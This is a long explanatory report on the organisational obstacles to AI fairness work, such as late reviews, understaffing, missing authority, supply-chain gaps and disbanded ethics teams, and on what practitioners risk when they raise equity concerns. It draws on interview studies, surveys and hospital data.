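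People interviewed by Ali and colleagues said ethics workers had good experiences when they reviewed a product while the team was still designing it, because their suggestions could influence its direction. More often, teams came to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it, then had to rush to make changes, if changes were still possible. Several participants described cases where the best solution was not to use AI for the feature. A team can accept that advice much more easily in week 3 than in week 10, when it would have to throw away most of its work.

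One ethics worker thought earlier contact would remove most of the anger product teams felt about delays, and wondered why teams still came "so late in the game." They came late partly because nobody required early reviews, although ethics workers wanted their leaders to do so. This left product managers to find time for reviews in schedules that were already full. Senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations through frequent releases. Company slogans such as Meta's "move fast" and Amazon's "bias for action" added to the pressure.

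Hostility doesn't seem to have been the main reason. A former employee of a large technology company said that nobody had opposed her suggestions, but teams told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ali and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, that companies treat ethics and product development as separate activities with different aims, which keeps the two apart until late in the process.

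Late consultation may also reinforce itself. In the invented schedule, a team that asks in week 10 sees a fairness check delay its launch by three weeks. The team may conclude that fairness checks are slow and put off the next one, although the same check would have caused no delay if started in week 3. None of the studies tests this directly, but it fits the ethics worker's view that the anger came from the timing.

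### What teams give up

Deng and colleagues report that in many studies, people doing responsible AI work had to work within timelines and budgets set by product teams. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that unreasonable time limits forced them to evaluate bias superficially, when they would have learned more from a longer investigation.

Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, call this "satisficing", or settling for a satisfactory result instead of the ideal one. They interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry, using systems that recommend content or products as their main example. They trace satisficing to competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win other people's support. A shortage of time can make all three worse, because negotiating for access to data or for a colleague's support takes time.

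A limited fairness check is often sensible, because checking the two groups most at risk before launch may prevent more harm than a complete check finished six months later. But the team has to know what a limited check can detect. If it tests 100 people from each group and finds no difference, there could still be a gap of five percentage points. A team that has to cut back can still get reliable results for some groups if it drops others, but it may get none if it tests fewer people in every group.

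Many practitioners leave fairness out of their decisions, so they never choose between a limited check and a complete one. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, published in December 2025, reports how 26 people with projects in 23 countries said they balanced fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen left fairness out of these decisions, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value.

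The four in the last group were willing to move a deadline. An AI consultant said she extended the schedule if she could not guarantee fair data. Some of those who saw fairness as negotiable also asked for more time when a problem was serious. Others delivered on schedule and told the customer or their supervisor that some fairness problems remained. This doesn't help users immediately, but it means someone knows about the problem and can fix it later. Some of the sixteen put the deadline first, and others cared most about the system's overall performance.

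When the researchers asked what made fairness difficult to achieve, however, only one of the 26 named a lack of time, while twelve named problems with data. This can be reconciled with the other complaints about deadlines, because people notice a shortage of time only when they try to do something that needs it. One developer explained, "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off." Given only a longer schedule, that developer would probably have spent the extra weeks on something else. Another possible reason is that twelve of the 26 had job titles in research or academia, where launch dates may matter less than in product teams.

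A company can pay for one part of a fairness check and leave out another. An AI engineer working in Ecuador found that data from the United States did not represent local Black people well, and that the model kept making mistakes on them. The company had its own team to create and label more suitable data, but the engineer said the team did not measure fairness because its main concern was performance. Better data may well have reduced the errors, but nobody could tell by how much without measuring errors for each group.

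### Too few people, and people working unpaid

Fairness checks need staff as well as time. According to Deng and colleagues, many studies describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. Companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to building the main model, which leaves few for fairness testing. Designers, policy specialists and people who work directly with users are also scarce, and often have little job security. Despite newer posts dedicated to responsible AI, practitioners still report a large staffing gap between it and the rest of AI development.

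The director who told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed his company's fairness team said this was partly because such teams are small. He argued that each product team should follow its own standards because "it's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products." His reasoning is practical, but checks won't be done under this approach if product teams lack the skills or staff to run them.

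A small fairness team is even less effective when product teams consult it late. Suppose four product teams share one fairness team, which can run one week-long test at a time, and all four plan to launch at the end of week 12. If they all ask for a test at the end of week 10, the first gets its results at the end of week 11 and the fourth at the end of week 14, two weeks after its launch. If they ask at the end of weeks 2, 3, 4 and 5, the same staff can test each product within a week of the request. Companies that plan in quarters are likely to have this problem, because many of their teams finish at once.

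Staff also need money. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said the questions that come up are whether a team can pay to replace a flawed data set or relabel it, and whether anyone has time to run an evaluation. When nobody had set aside funds, ethics workers sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay from its own project budget. A product manager who agrees is paying for a test that may delay the launch.

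Deng and colleagues describe two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which responsible AI teams tried to get outside specialists in the product's subject to help evaluate their models. They failed because the specialists weren't available when needed and the budgets were too small.

Volunteers like those in the study by Rakova and colleagues have often done this work. They can find problems that nobody has paid them to look for, but routine checks take them a long time. If a check takes 120 hours, one full-time employee can finish it in three weeks. A volunteer with four hours a week would need 30 weeks, or two and a half of the 12-week cycles in the example, and the product might have changed twice by then.

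Employees who volunteer to check products for fairness are also likely to lose their spare time just before a launch, when their official jobs are busiest and the product most needs checking. Managers seldom count this work in performance reviews, so they may not know how much their company depends on it. They may then see no reason to hire anyone to do it, since it appears to cost nothing.

Creating official responsible AI roles has not ended unpaid work. Deng and colleagues found that people in these roles often still had to do more than their jobs formally required, and that many studies link this to stress and burnout. Practitioners in several studies said that colleagues avoided the field for work with better resources. This leaves more work for those who remain, which may drive more of them away.

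### Start-ups, city governments and hospitals

Most of this evidence comes from technology companies, and large ones have resources that other organisations lack. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) interviewed engineers and researchers who build recommendation systems at big technology companies. In their field, separate legal, data and fairness teams share the work, but a start-up may have none of these teams.

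Deng and colleagues conclude that start-ups find it harder than large companies to support responsible AI. They cite a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, which found that people in small businesses understood why they should assess their models for bias, but that the pressure to survive left them little room to do it. A start-up that expects to run out of money in six months may reasonably see a three-week delay as a threat to its survival, while a large company would find the same delay only annoying.

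Start-ups also have fewer users, and so less data. A company with 2,000 users, 5% of them from a particular group, can test its product on at most 100 users from that group, which gives a margin of error of ±5.9 points at a 10% error rate. To narrow that margin, it would have to recruit people from outside its user base. But a small team may need agreement from fewer people to change its plans. The consultant who extended deadlines and the developer who had no fairness requirement both took part in a study of mostly small teams, so size alone doesn't determine what a team will do.

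City governments are a useful comparison because they don't have to satisfy investors. *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 36 employees from ten departments of one of the 15 largest cities in the United States. The interviews covered data and technology in general, and AI was only one part. In 2016, after a coalition of residents showed that race largely determined differences in health, income and quality of life, the city had created an Equity Office to assess every department's practices and recommend improvements.

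Even with an official office and an explicit commitment to racial equity, employees struggled to put equity into practice. They disagreed on what it meant, and a lack of formal roles and responsibilities weakened accountability. So even without a profit motive, an organisation may not give anyone the time or the duty to do the work. Cities also have competing priorities, above all delivering services quickly and cheaply. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which tight budgets led public agencies to put saving money ahead of equity when they designed or selected tools.

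The Equity Office helped recruit the first group of interviewees and asked to attend their interviews. Because the same office assessed the employees' departments, the researchers later worried that employees might have felt pressure to take part or to give approving answers. The researchers contacted people directly for the second round. Any remaining pressure would probably have made employees sound more positive, so the difficulties they reported are fairly credible. But the study covers only one city, which is unusual because many others have no equity office.

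The best numbers come from hospitals, because thousands of them have answered surveys about their AI. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients whose condition might get worse. Sixty-one per cent of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and only 44% for bias, according to a University of Minnesota announcement of the results, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). MedTech Dive specifies that these are percentages of the hospitals that used such models.

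The 44% figure probably understates how many hospitals did some testing. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health technology policy, reports from the same survey that 44% of hospitals with predictive AI tested all or most of their models for bias in 2023, and another 29% tested some or a few. Since the 44% figures match, Nong and colleagues probably counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

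| US hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Tested any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |

Between the two years, the share of hospitals that did any bias testing hardly changed, but the share that tested all or most of their models rose by 13 percentage points. Hospitals that already tested for bias seem to have begun testing more of their models. But in 2024, 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for bias. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, the testing may well be informal or absent.

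These rates look much higher than in the interviews with practitioners, only three of whom used explicit fairness measures. The two aren't directly comparable, because a hospital's representative chose from a list of answers, while the practitioners had to describe what they did. The hospital figures also don't distinguish a careful comparison of patient groups from a quick look at the results. About half of the hospitals responded to the 2024 survey. ASTP adjusted its figures for differences in characteristics such as size, ownership and location, but couldn't adjust for the possibility that hospitals with better procedures were more willing to answer.

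Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test models for accuracy and bias if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. ASTP found a similar pattern in 2024, with more testing in larger and urban hospitals. Smaller and poorer hospitals have the fewest resources for testing. They also more often buy finished products, which the developer may have designed for a different patient population, so they have the strongest reason to test models on their own patients.

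More staff would not fully solve this problem. A small rural hospital might admit 1,000 patients a year, 5% of them from a particular ethnic group. In one year it could test a model on only 50 patients from that group. At a 10% error rate, the margin of error would be ±8.3 percentage points, so the test could reveal only a very large gap. The hospital would need 20 years to test the model on 1,000 patients from the group. Twenty similar hospitals using the same model could reach that number in one year by combining their results, although the combined figure could still hide a problem that affected only one of them.

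## Responsibility without the authority to decide

Even with enough time, staff and data, a fairness check can only identify problems. Someone then has to decide whether to fix the product, and at many companies the people who run these checks can't make that decision. Colleagues expect them to deal with fairness, but they have no authority to spend money, assign engineers or delay a launch.

### Following a finding through a company

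Suppose a specialist tests a voice assistant three weeks before launch. The assistant gets 20% of words wrong for speakers of African American English and 10% for everyone else. A full repair would take four weeks, delaying the launch by one week.

The specialist sends the result to the product manager, who can approve the repair, ask for something quicker or launch the assistant as it is. People interviewed by Ali and colleagues said product managers often held power because they bring together the resources a product needs. If the product manager refuses the repair, the specialist can appeal to a senior executive. But a former engineer who had also done ethics work at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it meant getting in the way of a launch.

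At a company like this, leaving the gap alone has different consequences for each person involved.

| Person | What they can do about the gap | What happens to them if it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness specialist | Recommend a repair and try to persuade others | Has nothing to show for the work, and may get the blame later |
| Engineer | Repair the model, if the product manager allows time | Moves on to work that counts towards the team's target |
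| Product manager | Pay for the repair, or launch without it | Launches on time |
| Senior executive | Overrule the product manager | Usually nothing, unless the problem becomes public |
| Affected user | Complain, or stop using the assistant | Keeps having to repeat or rephrase requests |

The product manager has the most power over the repair but also an immediate reason not to order it, and the users, who have the strongest reason to want it, have almost no say.

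Ethics workers described most people on product teams as agreeable, although some became defensive about criticism and others acknowledged it but said they would not act on it. The ethics workers put more effort into interested teams and sometimes gave up on the others. Whether a gap in a product was addressed could therefore depend on whether the product manager cared about it.

One doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies pointed out that her team would not have existed without some support from leaders. She thought the team also needed the authority to require changes before a launch. A small minority of interviewees described companies where a committee had to approve sensitive products, but most could rely only on persuasion.

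Auditors have similar trouble getting companies to act. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people connected with AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Ali and colleagues report from this survey that 80% of auditors had made recommendations that were not implemented.

The 80% figure suggests that most auditors have had clients ignore a recommendation, but it does not measure how often this happens. An auditor whose clients had ignored one recommendation out of fifty would count towards it, and so would an auditor whose clients had ignored all fifty. AI audits can also cover security, labour practices or whether a product works at all, so some of the rejected recommendations probably had nothing to do with equity. Only 12 of the 56 auditors said they worked on a company's internal team.

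Costanza-Chock and colleagues note that internal auditors should in theory be well placed to get problems fixed, because they have the best access to the system. But companies seldom publish the results of internal audits, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone followed the recommendations. One exception is Amazon, which made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, showing that an internal finding can stop a product. There may be similar cases that never became public.

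### Whose job is it?

Sometimes nobody who receives a finding has a duty to respond to it. Unclear roles were among the most common complaints in the study by Rakova and colleagues. One interviewee said that raising something so new meant "we run into 'Whose job is this?'" Work on responsible AI could then go undone without consequences for anyone. Of the 26 interviewees, 14 worked on their initiatives alone, so the work could stop if they left.

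A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical concerns but found it difficult to get the team and the data scientist's managers to talk to each other. When asked about having the autonomy to make important decisions, the volunteer replied, "More senior people are making the decisions." Several other interviewees said colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. Colleagues may therefore take the same error rates more seriously when a director presents them than when an analyst does.

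Vague roles also have advantages. Most interviewees with official responsible AI jobs said they benefited from being able to shape their roles. A specialist with a loosely defined role can follow a speech recognition problem from the data team to the product team without asking whether it falls within her duties. But her colleagues may assume she is handling every problem, including ones she doesn't know about.

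Appointing an owner helps only if the owner has some power. Deng and colleagues found that more companies now have committees and boards to oversee responsible AI, but studies of formal review boards suggest that such boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority or money. A board that can only advise is in much the same position as the specialist with the voice assistant, although a product manager may find the board harder to ignore.

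### Decoupling

Decoupling is organisational sociologists' term for the gap between an organisation's stated policy, its daily practice and the results. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while everyday work carries on largely out of managers' sight. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the school may give little attention to measures of achievement, and then nobody can tell whether pupils are learning more.

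In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't follow the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it, but what they do has little connection with the policy's intended result. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling had become more common because the public now expects organisations to be transparent, and a policy nobody follows looks like a moral failure.

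Suppose a company launches 40 products a year and requires a fairness check for each. If its teams complete only 10 checks, that is policy–practice decoupling. If they complete all 40, find serious gaps in 12 products and fix only three of those products, that is means–ends decoupling. In the second case, the company can truthfully report that every product had a fairness check, even though nine went on sale with serious gaps that its teams had found.

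Means–ends decoupling is more likely when results are hard to measure. Managers can easily count completed checks, but the company may lack the data to tell whether its products have become fairer. An executive who sees that all 40 checks were completed, but sees no data on fairness, can sincerely believe that the policy is working.

Bromley and Powell wrote that means–ends decoupling is also more likely when people inside an organisation promote a cause from outside it, and when the organisation faces outside demands that follow different logics, as when investors want frequent launches and the public wants fair products. Ali and colleagues conclude that AI ethics is a good candidate for this kind of decoupling. They prefer this explanation to "ethics washing", the accusation that companies fabricate or exaggerate their commitment, because some ethics workers do get products changed, though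 inconsistently.

If the theory is right, work on the outside cause should become isolated from the organisation's main business. Ali and colleagues tested this on a small scale by contacting ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances can't represent the industry, but the result is still striking because product managers are the people who would have to act on such a team's findings.

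According to Deng and colleagues, earlier studies often described a gap between companies' principles and technical teams' daily work, while recent ones report compulsory checklists and internal audits. This is good evidence that policy–practice decoupling has decreased at some firms, but much weaker evidence about means–ends decoupling, because practitioners can report that a checklist exists without knowing whether it made any product fairer.

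### Disability inclusion as somebody else's job

Companies can isolate equity work by giving responsibility for one group of users to separate specialists. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, examined what this meant for disabled people at one large technology company. They interviewed 25 practitioners who had worked on generative AI, including data scientists, safety analysts, product managers and designers.

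The company had separate guidelines for accessibility and responsible AI. The accessibility guidelines gave detailed requirements for conventional screens and apps, and each product team usually checked its own work against them. The responsible AI guidelines were more general, and a central team usually handled those reviews. The company generally had no process for deciding which guidelines applied to a problem that could fall under either set.

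One research manager tested an image generator that drew a disabled person as an angry old man in a wheelchair. The accessibility guidelines did not address stereotypes in model output. The responsible AI guidelines seemed a better fit, but reviewers concentrated on other groups. A safety analyst said their tests covered gender, race and religion, but "we never focused on disability."

The two sets of rules could also conflict. One team wanted to launch a feature that would let blind people ask questions about an image. Responsible AI policy required a filter that blocked pornography and other inappropriate content, so blind users could not get descriptions of pictures that sighted users could see. A safety analyst thought the company should make an exception, but senior leaders had to approve any exceptions.

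Even when everyone agreed that a problem existed, they could disagree about who should fix it. A design manager on a software product described a dispute with the hardware team over an accessibility fault, in which each side insisted that the other was responsible for it. "It was like a hot potato," she said. The research manager said all of his recent accessibility projects had come back to the question of who would pay for the staff, research and data. He wanted to know why product teams had not included disabled people in their original budgets.

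Some practitioners noticed problems but did not pursue them. A research engineer found that an early version of a model over-represented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy among disabled people. He traced the problem to particular training data but never tried to change the data because doing so was complicated. A data scientist working with speech recordings found some that were unintelligible, and a colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody confirmed this or had a plan for such recordings, so the data scientist left them out. If the colleague was right, the analysis excluded the people for whom a speech product was least likely to work.

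All six researchers worked for the company they studied, and five list Google as their employer. This probably helped them understand its procedures, but other companies may divide the work differently. They usually interviewed only one person from each team, so they could not check whether the hardware team remembered the dispute the same way.

### When other companies build the parts

A senior executive could in principle have settled the dispute between the hardware and software teams, because both worked for the same company. But when a product combines models and data from several companies, nobody has authority over all of those companies.

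The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 that computing had a "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a system that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for what it does. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that online services have made it harder to assign responsibility. A company that once installed a finished component in its own product now often sends data to a supplier's model and receives an answer. The supplier keeps control of the model and can change it at any time.

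Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how much of this chain each company can see. A company may know little about others only one or two steps away. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition and is on sale to universities. Suppose the system fails to recognise students with darker skin more often than others:

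| Organisation | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| University | Complaints from students | Stop using the software |
| Software company | Failed recognitions, but perhaps not students' race | Change its settings or its supplier |
| Amazon | How the model works, but perhaps not that universities use it for exams | Retrain the model |

Each party has some power, but the one that can fix the model may know the least about the students. Deng and colleagues note that this lack of knowledge can also prevent a supplier from auditing its own service for bias.

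*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why warnings aren't passed along the chain. Companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several parts interact, and appear only once somebody uses the finished system.

System prompts, the standing instructions companies give a language model before a user types anything, can produce this kind of interaction. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in a chain can add its own prompt but can't see the others'. For example, one company might tell a model to treat standard grammar as a sign of professionalism, and another might tell it to rank customers' messages by how professional they sound. Neither instruction mentions race, but together they could push messages in African American English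 to the bottom of the list. If either company checked only its own prompt for fairness, it might find nothing wrong.

People may have limited visibility into the rest of the chain, and they may also decide that what happens there is not their concern. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer or were beyond their power to address. Widder and Nafus connect this with modular development, in which engineers divide software into parts so that each person can work on one without understanding the rest. This is efficient, but an engineer who adapts a speech model can easily assume that whoever collected the recordings thought about accents, while the collectors assume that the engineer will test for differences.

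In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares this with Nike, which at first denied responsibility for sweatshop conditions because subcontractors made its shoes. Public pressure eventually made that position hard to defend. But it is easier to trace a shoe to a factory than a transcription error to a decision about training data. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result in AI as a "nobody's fault" environment, where poor records let each company plausibly blame another.

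It is unknown how often this leaves a real fairness problem unrepaired. Cobbe and colleagues reason from the way companies build and sell AI services, while Widder and Nafus report engineers' views. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document which companies depend on which. Deng and colleagues also found limited attention to supply chains in the studies they reviewed, but they expect the problem to grow as more products rely on other companies' generative models.

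### Reorganisations and closed teams

Frequent reorganisations can undo the relationships that fairness specialists depend on. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues that he had three bosses in three months during his internship at an engagement-driven company. He could not find out what earlier teams had learned, so he risked repeating their projects. He thought the company treated its structure like its products, constantly making small changes to see whether they improved its metrics.

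Reorganisations disrupt everyone's work, but they do the most damage to people who rely on persuasion. A product manager who gets a new boss still controls a budget, whereas a fairness specialist who loses a sympathetic product manager has to earn a stranger's trust. If it takes her two months to earn a team's trust and the company reorganises every six months, she spends a third of her time rebuilding support she already had.

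Moharana and colleagues interviewed several people who had lost contacts in this way. A design manager found an accessibility expert who seemed able to help her team, but then the expert's group went through a reorganisation and layoffs. A product manager with more than ten years' experience remembered a central accessibility team that held office hours. More recently, it had seemed to offer only tools and templates.

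A researcher in the same study said technology companies alternate between making a central team responsible for this work and distributing responsibility across product teams. Specialists on a central team can compare products and disagree with a product manager without risking their own appraisal, but they may hear about problems late. Specialists inside a product team hear about problems earlier, but may report to the person whose launch they would delay.

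Some of the largest companies have closed or broken up whole teams since 2022. In September of that year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who examined possible harms from new products. Their work covered much more than equity. Meta said most of them would continue similar work elsewhere in the company.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe how Twitter, after users noticed bias in the way it cropped photographs, published the code and offered prizes to people who could demonstrate harm. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off almost all of its machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, which worked on equity. The company-wide layoffs affected about half of Twitter's staff, and Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million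 a day.

In March 2023, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, so its work covered more than equity. It once had about 30 members, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left seven. At the time, a vice-president told the team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams.

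Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to *The Information*. Fairness was a large part of the team's work. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI. The change may have brought specialists into product design earlier, as many ethics workers had asked, but it also placed them in a group whose main job was to launch products.

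These cases show that a team has little protection when its existence depends on executives' continued support. They don't show that the industry as a whole has cut equity work. Closures attract more press coverage than new roles do, and Deng and colleagues found that dedicated responsible AI roles became more common over roughly the same period.

Changes of this kind continued in 2026, when OpenAI's head of ethics left and Google transferred about 90 people from its AI laboratory, DeepMind, to its global affairs division. Ethics covers far more than equity, so neither change is direct evidence of a cut in fairness work. In formal structure, though, Google's transfer was the opposite of Meta's in 2023, because it moved staff out of the laboratory that builds the company's models.

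## What raising concerns costs individuals, and how they work around limits

A practitioner who finds a serious gap but can't order a fix can stay silent, try to persuade the product team, appeal to someone more senior, refuse the work, leave the company or go public. Most research on these choices covers ethical concerns in general, of which equity is a small part.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered the survey, and 21 of them also gave interviews. Respondents had been programming for 17 years on average, and only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. Seventeen respondents wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Only three named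 inequality, but several concerns that the researchers counted under other headings were also about people whom a product excluded or treated worse. People with strong concerns were probably the most likely to take part, so the survey is more useful for its accounts of what happened after people had concerns than for estimating how common any concern is.

### From staying silent to going public

Staying silent is the safest choice in the short term, and people with little security have the most reason to make it. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on the US H-1B work visa who lose their jobs often have very little time to find another before they must leave the country. Savings made it easier to act. One interviewee had received life insurance money after a parent's death and no longer needed the salary.

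Persuasion takes time and some goodwill, and it worked best when the concern fitted the employer's existing plans. An engineer who reported a safety problem in a construction crane simulation got a thorough investigation, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. An interviewee working on virtual reality suggested offering different skin colours and controls for people with one hand, and was told that "nobody asked for it." Both suggestions could have improved the product, but her employer did not see a lack of choice as a fault. A product manager might see the voice assistant's 10-point gap the same way. If the company never promised to serve speakers of African American English, the specialist's fault report can look like a request for a new feature.

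Escalating a concern can bring in someone with the power to overrule a manager, but it can also damage the practitioner's career. One engineer worked on software that decided whether properties qualified for insurance. The client wanted the software to round down the properties' GPS coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. He suggested adding a third answer, besides yes and no, for properties near a boundary. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An interviewee in the aid sector told senior managers that a job-matching app did not vet employers properly, and quoted the organisation's code of ethics. A director replied that the interviewee's contract prevented dismissal, but that their career in the sector was "pretty much over."

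Refusal puts the practitioner's job at risk but can force a quick decision. An engineer on hospital software believed a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to do the work and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered the update. Other people refused more quietly, by asking for a different project or deliberately doing poor work. A transfer is easiest for senior staff at companies with many projects, and the original project usually continues without them. One interviewee thought a group ultimatum was more likely to work, because a company can replace one engineer more easily than a large part of its staff.

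Refusing to work can stop a harmful product, but it is less useful when the harm comes from work that nobody has done. One consultant had to build a model to help a lender find people likely to take on unsustainable debt. The lender needed that work, so the consultant had some leverage. Speakers of African American English, however, need someone to collect recordings and retrain the voice assistant's model. An engineer who stops working can threaten to delay the launch, but this does not improve the assistant for those speakers.

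Practitioners who resign stop contributing to the harm, and occasionally the project ends too, but the organisation loses the person most likely to raise the next problem. One contractor heard that his client had cancelled the project after he resigned. Another respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly.

Raising concerns can cost someone much more than a salary. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked company shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A resignation can also influence lawmakers. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms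 and beyond*, cites a report from September 2026 that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. Both researchers were worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Someone who resigns over high error rates for one group of users will probably get much less attention.

The best-known public dispute involving equity is over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental cost and the biases they learn from their training data. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record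 on diversity. Google ended her employment immediately.

Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the company had accepted her resignation. He also said she had submitted the paper too late for a proper internal review and that it ignored recent research on reducing bias and energy use. More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, but did not say Google had been wrong to let her go. The paper came out in 2021 and became widely known, probably helped by the publicity, but Gebru had lost her position inside the company that was building the models.

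### Who bears the risk

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised groups take in this field. The researchers concluded that individuals are left to carry the risk of ethics work because companies have no routine process for raising problems. One former employee of a large technology company said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. The trust and safety worker had started AI ethics work at a previous company, and left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if a product went wrong after launch. He felt unprotected and thought the company ignored the stress this caused. Four of the 25 interviewees refused to be recorded.

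Interviewees said the pressure was often greater for people from marginalised groups. A Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies observed that the people most committed to the work often came from these groups, and that their own experience of discrimination made it more personal. She felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening. Some of the replies reminded her of racist and misogynistic internet forums, but she felt her position required her to stay diplomatic. People like her may therefore speak up more often and face more hostility when they do, which could explain the greater pressure. The study did not measure how often anyone lost a job or promotion.

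*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) examines what makes people feel free to criticise. The study involved 16 people in four existing teams, three from two large companies and one made up of activists. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary uses of AI. In interviews afterwards, all but one of the players compared the game with their team's usual discussions.

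Several participants from the companies said they would hold back if a manager were present or if they did not know their colleagues' views. But members of one team that played alongside its manager said they spoke freely. One woman had learned that people thought her too negative, and now saved her disagreement for the issues she felt most strongly about. She was not an engineer, and said she might doubt herself if she disagreed with an engineer who had been there for 20 years. She discussed fairness and privacy with her whole group but raised job losses to AI with only some of them, so fairness may be a relatively safe subject on some teams. The study had too few participants to separate the effects of gender, seniority and profession.

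A larger survey seems to contradict the finding that marginalised practitioners have a harder time. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, recruited through a website that pays research participants. Their questions covered many ethical issues, including privacy, accessibility and misinformation. About 57% reported ethical issues in their employer's software, and the researchers asked this group what happened when they noticed them.

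| Practitioners who reported ethical issues | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt that their employer valued their opinions on these issues | 61% |
| Rarely or never had the ability to intervene | 25% |
| Rarely or never gave their views to senior colleagues | 19% |
| Said their views rarely or never influenced the final product | 27% |

Women were more likely than men to feel valued and to share their views with senior colleagues. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued and to say that their views had influenced the product. However, the two largest groups were white men from richer Western countries and Black women from poorer ones, mainly in Africa. Race and country overlapped so strongly that the survey can't show which of them explains the difference. Seventy-two respondents were South African, and Olson and colleagues think that South African workplaces may involve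 employees more in decisions. Comparing Black and white practitioners within one country would better test the accounts of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, most of whom worked in or around large technology companies.

The survey also found that people who shared their views more often were more likely to say that those views affected the product. This may be because speaking up brings results, but also because people stop speaking up when nothing comes of it. If people do stop, a manager who ignores several concerns will hear fewer and could wrongly conclude that the product has improved.

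### Stress and burnout

In the 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, some engineers described serious distress. One spent weeks in bed with depression after an attempt to escalate a concern failed. The engineer who had objected to the insurance software quit several jobs over ethical concerns, and once vomited in the car park before work. He later avoided getting too involved in new jobs so that he could leave more easily.

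Dedicated fairness work brings its own strain. The trust and safety worker described having to tell teams to cancel a product even though people in his position were often too junior to make that decision. Managers also overlook much of this work, which the 2026 review links to burnout. A 2022 article in *MIT Technology Review* described burnout among responsible AI staff who felt undervalued.

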